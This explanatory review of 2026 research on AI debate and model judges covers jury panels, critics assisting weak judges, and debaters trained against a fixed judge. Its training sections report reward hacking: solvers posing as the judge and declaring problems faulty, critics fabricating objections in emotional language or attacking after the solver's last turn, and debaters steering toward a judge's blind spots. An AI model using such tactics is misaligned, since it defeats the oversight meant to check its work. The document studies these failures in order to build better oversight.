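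### Panels of models

None of the model panels in the same study became significantly more accurate from start to finish. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after a debate, went from 50.5% to 53.8% accuracy, and panels of seven went from 52.5% to 56.3%. These totals are close to 50% partly by design, because the team gave most members a true belief in half of the panels and a false belief in the other half. After the debate, three-member panels voted correctly 95% of the time when most members had been given a true belief, and 12% of the time when most had been given a false one. These results show how a shared error affects a vote, but not how often models would share errors without being told to.

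When panels of three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after the discussion (p = .022). The drop amounts to 19 of the 386 panels, and part of it comes from the scoring, because about 16 panels never agreed and the team counted them as wrong.

When panels did not have to reach a consensus, 25% of the judge copies in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Starting with the correct answer did not make a lone copy less likely to switch. In three-member panels, lone copies given the true belief abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted the correct answer 18% of the time. In seven-member panels, the figures were 17% and 9%.

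Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that incorrect positions may be more persuasive among identical judges. They tested the difference in three-member panels and it was not significant, so the firmer finding is that minorities conform whether they are right or wrong. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five models with varied personas. In the seven-member panels, 11% of the minority judges given the true belief abandoned the correct answer, and 28% of those given the false belief adopted it. The debate lowered the accuracy of these panels from 61% to 58%, and discussion then raised it to 64% (p = .006). The team changed the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible.

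Models can share mistakes without being instructed to. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges of other models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Nobody argued for opposing answers, and the judges could see the reference solution, so the task was much easier than judging a debate. The best single judge was right 89.6% of the time. They then formed every possible panel of three from the five best judges, and voting added 0.06 percentage points.

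Three judges with independent mistakes, each right 89% of the time, would together reach about 97%. The panel fell 7 points short of that, which implies that the models mostly failed on the same items. Some of those items may have had a faulty answer key, which no panel could overcome. The choice of judges may also have contributed. The five most accurate models all came from two families, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, so every panel of three contained at least two models from the same family. Laddha and colleagues also let the models criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own. This lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried, including panels that mixed different models.

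## Judging answers to code and logic problems, 2026

Judges in the story experiments often went wrong because nobody showed them the decisive passage. On a programming problem, the judge can read both the problem and the proposed program, but must work out whether the program is right. Kenton et al. had found mixed results for debate on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal investigated when debate helps with such tasks.

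### One solution and one critic

A model called the proposer writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees with it. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it has judged to be wrong, and if the critic agrees with the proposer, there is no opposing side. This makes the debate looser than those in the earlier experiments.

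The team compared four formats, using the same solutions in nearly all of them:

- Solution alone: the judge sees the problem and the solution, with no speeches.
- Consultancy: the proposer also defends its solution, and there is no critic.
- Debate without rebuttals: the judge sees the solution and the critic's first message.
- Debate: the judge also sees the later speeches from both sides.

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from the CodeContests+ collection, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, then applies it to a new grid and must get every cell right.

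### Measuring the gain

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would have had a respectable accuracy. The team therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict / (2 × correct uses of the verdict + all mistakes)

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 incorrect ones. The judge is right 80% of the time. Its F1 is 130/150, or 0.87, for correct solutions and 30/50, or 0.60, for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.73. A judge that accepted all 100 would be right 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.41.

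The table shows how often each model solved the tasks by itself and how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy.

| Pair | Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Larger Qwen | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
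| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points |
| Smaller Qwen | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. A commenter objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge just for dividing its verdicts more evenly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random gets 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal calculated in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that this effect explains only about one point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose significantly, by 10.9 points for Claude, 10.8 for Gemini and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair.

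The gain is smaller when the judge does better without a critic. It fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the team gave the larger Qwen judge simpler instructions, and to 3.3 points when the team kept the original instructions but used the 122B model as the judge. The score with debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while the score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to about 0.8. The team treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for the original judge.

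### A critic who knows more than the judge

Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't explain why debate helped only some pairs. The team found a better predictor in how well the critic classified solutions compared with a judge that saw only the solution. Going by the published error rates, the critic's macro-F1 was about 20 points higher than the judge's in the larger Qwen pair, 18 in the Gemini pair and 12 in the Claude pair. It was less than a point higher in the smaller Qwen pair and about 6 points lower in the gpt-oss pair.

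Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three that benefited also contained the most capable models, so the critic's lead may partly be a proxy for general ability. The result with the stronger Qwen judge gives some further support for a link between the critic's lead and debate's gain, because both shrank when the judge improved.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of solutions. The same commenter said the set-up sounded more like a grader with extra assistance than adversarial debate. The experiment shows the value of an independent critique, but not how judges would cope with a critic trained to win.

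### False acceptances and false rejections

The judge rules on a single solution here, so the two kinds of mistake can be separated. The table gives their rates per 100 solutions.

| Pair | False acceptances: solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | False rejections: solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
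| Larger Qwen | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Smaller Qwen | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

False acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of five pairs and four formats. This is a sign of real leniency, because the judges saw more correct solutions than incorrect ones and so had more chances to reject wrongly than to accept wrongly. Laddha and colleagues found a similar pattern without debate, with false acceptances making up about 60% to 65% of the errors of their three best small judges.

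On the logic puzzles, hearing only the proposer's defence (consultancy) made judges more willing to accept any solution, correct or not. It nearly eliminated false rejections, but it raised the Claude judge's false acceptances from 16.0 per 100 solutions with no speeches to 27.7. Adding a critic (debate) lowered the rate to 18.5, still slightly higher than with no speeches. For this judge, debate did better than showing the solution alone because it led to fewer false rejections.

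Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems, where consultancy was also a weak baseline. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.68 with consultancy and 0.75 with debate. It was also 0.75 when the judge saw the solution alone, so the critic had only undone the harm from the proposer's defence.

Even where debate helped most, judges in debates still accepted roughly 22% of the incorrect solutions in the Gemini pair, 33% in the larger Qwen pair and 47% in the Claude pair. The team considers false acceptances the more harmful mistake in training because they reward a model for flawed work, whereas false rejections only withhold a reward.

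In an earlier experiment, published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two GPT-5-mini debaters each propose a program and defend it before a GPT-5-nano judge, which could accept both, one or neither. The judge accepted 90% of incorrect programs after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when a judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right.

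The team later blamed faulty tests for much of this. An automated review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task described a date range that included both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should contain ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. Some of the 90% were therefore probably correct verdicts. The number is unclear because judges in consultancy faced the same faulty tests.

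### Fabricated objections

A critic can also mislead the judge by attacking a correct solution. On the logic puzzles, this happened only once in 120 debates for Gemini and twice in 119 for Claude. On the programming problems, the rate per 100 solutions was 3.0 for gpt-oss, 3.5 for the larger Qwen pair and 10.7 for the smaller pair, whose critic attacked about one in six of the correct programs it saw. All five critics approved incorrect solutions more often than they attacked correct ones.

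The team thinks a false objection is easier to make convincing for code than for logic puzzles. A false rule for a logic puzzle has to fit several visible examples, but a judge who isn't running a program can easily miss a mistake in a description of what it does. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a step that reduces a counter, so it got −1 instead of the expected 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

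The totals in the table set an upper limit on how often judges accepted such objections. The Gemini judge made no false rejections, so it dismissed the one fabricated objection it saw. The smaller Qwen judge made 7.5 false rejections per 100 solutions and faced 10.7 fabricated objections, so it dismissed at least 30% of them. The other two judges of code made about as many false rejections as their critics made fabricated objections. They may have accepted nearly all of these objections, or dismissed some and rejected other correct programs for unrelated reasons.

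Judges sometimes invented the bug themselves. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the larger Qwen judge rejected the program because it thought one line would overwrite the end of a list. The line just above prevents that. The judge's instructions told it to verify the program independently and to find a specific failing input before rejecting it. The team suspects that these instructions encouraged the judge to make up a failing input, and therefore tried the simpler instructions.

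### Checking a criticism or taking it on authority

A judge can test a criticism against the problem or simply assume that the critic is right. Two of the programming debates show the difference.

In the first case, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, and a given total of subtree sizes, *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program treated a total as too small only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again and tried three nodes with a total of 3, which neither debater had tested. The judge rejected the program because it didn't refuse this input, even though the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5.

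In the second case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct answer was 1. The critic identified the failing input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrote out a table of checks, but it didn't read the relevant lines properly and included a special case for zero that the program didn't contain. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how common each response was, the team had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and fill in a questionnaire. Claude Opus recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples, or had only restated a debater's claims. The table shows how often judges did their own work when their verdict was correct.

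| Pair | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges did less of their own checking after a critic had spoken. The team concludes that debate helps only when the judge treats criticism as a claim to verify. No human checked Claude's labels, but the fall from 82% to 16% is too large to be sampling error.

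It is less clear that deference explains why debate failed to help these judges. The gpt-oss judge did its own checks far less often in debate than in consultancy, yet its error rate fell slightly, from 18.1% to 16.9%. It had replaced those checks with the opinion of a critic that was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. A judge that copied a much better critic would have improved without checking anything.

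The judges that did benefit may also have been copying. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of their critic's, as copying would produce. Elasky and colleagues report that, on code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (the share of solutions it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They later wrote that this behaviour "is likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify.

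Problem difficulty explains part of that fall, because critics tend to go wrong on harder problems, where the judge would struggle too. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may miss the same errors. But a judge can accept the critic's conclusion and then write steps to support it, and the questionnaire would count those steps as checking. A better test would give the judge false criticisms on easy problems that it can solve alone.

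*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models acted as court judges. The researchers planted an error in a lawyer's argument and made the correct record available. Judges adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but under ordinary instructions they named and corrected it 9% of the time. Instructions that spelled out the duty to correct errors raised this to 25%. Most rulings therefore neither repeated nor mentioned the error. The judges may have checked the record without saying so, or remembered the case from training.

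### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that rejects a flawed solution gets credit for the verdict even if its objection is mistaken. In the smaller Qwen pair, 30% to 75% of the correct rejections, depending on the format, counted as lucky in the review because the judge hadn't done the work needed to justify them.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to problems in fields such as medicine, science and programming, along with experts' descriptions of the errors. They tested separately whether models could recognise a flawed solution and whether they could identify the error. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but was worse at identifying the error. The tests involved no debate, so they show what judges can do by themselves.

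The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program but misdescribed its bug. The best model found the flaw in the argument only 40% of the time, compared with 77% in a broader set of flawed arguments. Human programmers found it 26% and 60% of the time. Experts often disagreed about these cases, and another model graded the answers, so some apparent failures may have been reasonable answers. Still, both people and models seem worse at finding flaws in an argument when its conclusion is right.

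In a debate, a critic can be right that a program fails while giving a false reason. A judge who accepts the criticism gets the verdict right, and training then rewards the critic for a bad argument. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter rule for judges of answers that cite outdated documents. The judge gets credit only if it names the document and says that a newer one has replaced it, not if it flags the document for a content error.

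A judge that chooses the right answer for a wrong reason may also choose wrongly in other cases. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models compared two sets of advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose the set that human experts preferred. o3 recognised that the other set exceeded the limit, while o3-mini cited the winning set's label, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. An advertisement of any length could carry that label, so a model trained on o3-mini's judgments could learn to add it and ignore the limit.

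Wang and colleagues then compared the reasons models gave for their verdicts with those experts gave. The two OpenAI models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as well. When the team trained a judge only to reach the right verdict, its reasons matched the experts' less than before. A judge rewarded only when both its verdict and its reasons were good was more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone, by 3 and 7 points on two separate tests. The experts' lists are an imperfect standard, since a judge may have a sound reason that no expert wrote down, but the improvement suggests that learning the right reasons helps a judge with new cases.

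## Debaters trained against a model judge

A judge's mistake produces one wrong verdict when researchers are only testing the judge, but when the judge's votes are the reward in training, the mistake can also train the debater to repeat an argument that happened to fool the judge.

Most debaters in earlier experiments had adapted to their judge only slightly or not at all. The self-play experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was an exception, and training the debaters made the judge slightly more accurate on reading questions. In 2026, two teams trained models to solve mathematics problems under a weaker model judge. One team reported that debate protected the judge from exploitation, and the other reported that the debaters learned to exploit it.

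### Errors that a debater can repeat

How much a judge's error harms training depends on whether the debater can cause it again. Two judges could both accept 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones before training. One errs at random, so every wrong solution has a 10% chance of passing, however the solver words it. The other always accepts wrong solutions that mention a famous theorem and rejects all other wrong solutions, and at first 10% of wrong solutions mention one.

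The random judge gives wrong solutions an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.9. Training therefore favours correct solutions, and the solver can't raise a wrong solution's reward by changing its style. The other judge gives a reward of 1 to a wrong solution that mentions a theorem. The solver learns to mention one whenever it is stuck, so the judge goes from accepting 10% of its wrong solutions to accepting all of them, even though the judge hasn't changed.

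If the random judge votes eight times, a wrong solution gets five or more votes only about once in 2,300 attempts. The judge with the fixed weakness votes the same way all eight times.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The team compared three formats:

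- One speaker: the solver writes a solution and the judge votes on it eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept the solution.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
- Critic and rebuttal: the solver also replies to the critique before the vote.

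The solver chooses its own answer, so the rules never force it to defend a false one. Training updates a single model that plays both roles. For these formats, the team used the official answers only to measure results. They also did a separate run with the official answers as the reward, which served as an upper benchmark.

To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

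correlation = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here the judge accepts *a* correct and *b* incorrect solutions, and rejects *c* correct and *d* incorrect ones. The result is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example below, a solver gets better at persuading the judge but no better at mathematics.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Correlation |
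|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| After training | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

The reward rises by 0.13 while the correlation falls by half. Someone who saw only the reward would think that the solver had improved.

### How the judge's reliability changed

With one speaker, the correlation fell steadily during training. The solver's accuracy peaked and then declined, even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

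The difference between the peaks was small. On problems kept out of training, the solver reached 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the official answers supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed high. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The lone solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared problems faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A solver trained with a critic did not learn to pose as the judge, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

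Some of the critic's apparent protection may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate by three quarters in debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. A solver that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. However, both players seemed to stop improving around 40% of the way through training, and accuracy then levelled off instead of falling. Training a lone solver at the lower rate would show how much of the difference comes from the critic.

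When the team showed the judge two independent solutions to compare and rewarded the one it preferred, the solver exploited the judge even faster than in the one-speaker format. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and neither solution included criticism of the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training with one speaker, so they concluded that the critic must be trained too. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected among many drafts instead of training the models and found that optimising the critic added little. Selection can only find arguments the model already produces, which may explain the different results.

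Kenton and colleagues also trained models on a fifth of the problems. The solver that learned from official answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller for a lone solver rewarded by the judge. The team suggests that a judge's weakness is much the same on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a model could learn a trick that works on the judge from a few problems and use it on all of them.

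### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could probably no longer solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

The weakened judge's reliability held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone and worst with one speaker. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had brought no advantage. The weakened judge's correlation started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate.

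The debaters did not argue more honestly in front of the weakened judge. The critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. In the rebuttal, the solver used emphatic formatting and accused the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to check.

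Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon learned during training to ignore this instruction, because solving the problems earned more votes, and its accuracy peaked about as high as usual. The critic kept inventing errors. The team calls this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

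### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

In early runs with no word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge had a verbosity bias, which the critic had learned to exploit. The main experiments avoided this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, but these limits may also have prevented the critic from properly explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge.

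They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, condemning solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were correct. In a longer format, it learned to approve a solution first and attack it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued, and a stronger judge did the same more slowly. These results come from a single set of training runs.

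A solver can keep improving while its judge gets worse, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones. After the critic learns to make convincing false objections, the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. It still accepts correct solutions three times as often as incorrect ones, so training continues to favor them. Training stops favoring them if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts both kinds equally often.

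The false objections still matter if someone later uses the trained model as a critic. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Critique length may also have contributed. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques of several hundred words, and the Gemini critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit. In both experiments, a critic that could write at length was able to exploit a weak judge.

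A critic seems to remove some of the judge's exploitable errors and slow the discovery of others. With a critic, the solver no longer learned to pose as the judge, but the judge still became less reliable, especially when the team had weakened the judge. The critic can also exploit different errors in the judge, because it earns votes by getting correct solutions rejected. In mathematics, the benefit outweighed this harm when critiques were short and the judge was reasonably capable. Without those conditions, training can replace false acceptances with false rejections.

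When Kenton and colleagues used the official answers to train the critic to classify solutions, it learned to do so fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly, so the critic's ability was not the main limit. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

### Steering a debate towards the judge's blind spot

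A judge's rare error can decide every debate if the debaters choose what the judge has to check. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer the debate towards subjects on which the judge makes systematic mistakes. Carro and colleagues report that he showed, in a paper with Witte and Akata, that such mistakes could let a dishonest debater win.

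The prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal can illustrate the problem. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91, which is 7 times 13, is prime, but is right about every other number. Alice claims there are 78,499 primes. Whenever she splits a range in half and gives a count for each half, her only error is to count 91 as prime. Bob can object only to the half that contains 91, so after about twenty halvings the judge has to decide whether 91 is prime. Alice therefore wins every time, even though the judge is wrong about only one number in a million. If the judge instead made random errors at the same rate, she would win about one game in a million.

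Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy, since the other jurors could outvote one who thinks 91 is prime. This works only if the others don't share the mistake.

It is hard to find model judges that make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often copies of a model made the same mistakes when judging answers without a debate. On one benchmark, the correlation between the errors of Qwen3 copies was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 means they always erred together. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either. Laddha and colleagues note that choosing judges whose mistakes don't overlap would require knowing which items each one gets wrong, which nobody knows when the judges are in use.

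Carro and colleagues found that panels helped people more than they helped models, but the debaters in their study argued for assigned statements. A trained debater could instead look for the claim on which a particular jury is most likely to fail. Voudouris and his co-authors consider performance on such worst-case claims crucial, and an average over ordinary questions doesn't measure it.

### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

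*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a UK AISI post, proposes changing the rules of debate instead of the judge. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to that share of questions and replace the judge's answer to any of them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when up to that share of answers is wrong.

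In the prime-counting game, Bob could mark 91 and defeat Alice's false total. But if Alice gave the true total, he could still defeat her by marking 7 and declaring that it isn't prime. She could defend the claim that there are more than 70,000 primes, because changing one answer would not make it false. The rule therefore guards against accepting false claims, but it also rejects some true claims that depend on a few answers.

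The protection also depends on which questions researchers use to measure the judge's errors. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but if trained debaters chose half of their final questions from that 1%, the judge would be wrong in about half of the debates. Researchers can observe the questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers most of them correctly.

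Bob's rule could be too complicated to write down, so Irving suggested using a saved copy of Bob to decide which questions to mark. The researchers would reset the copy before each question and test it on a sample of questions to check that it did not mark too many. This resembles the cross-examination technique from the physics debates. The copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy before the debate began, which Irving thought could be very hard.

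In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions without known answers. He also gave the example of a debate about whether a particular program ever stops running. The judge's answers relevant to that program might be such a small share of all possible answers that Bob could replace every one of them, leaving Alice with no way to defend a true claim.

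Irving acknowledged in another comment that systematic human bias could make the method unsafe even if people evaluated every branch of an argument instead of letting debaters choose one. His example was AI safety research, where people tend to be optimistic about new proposals.

Irving suggested estimating the error rate by comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another option was to raise the permitted share of replaced answers until debate stopped being useful for a task, then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing", because it would set the limit by what keeps debate competitive rather than by what is safe.
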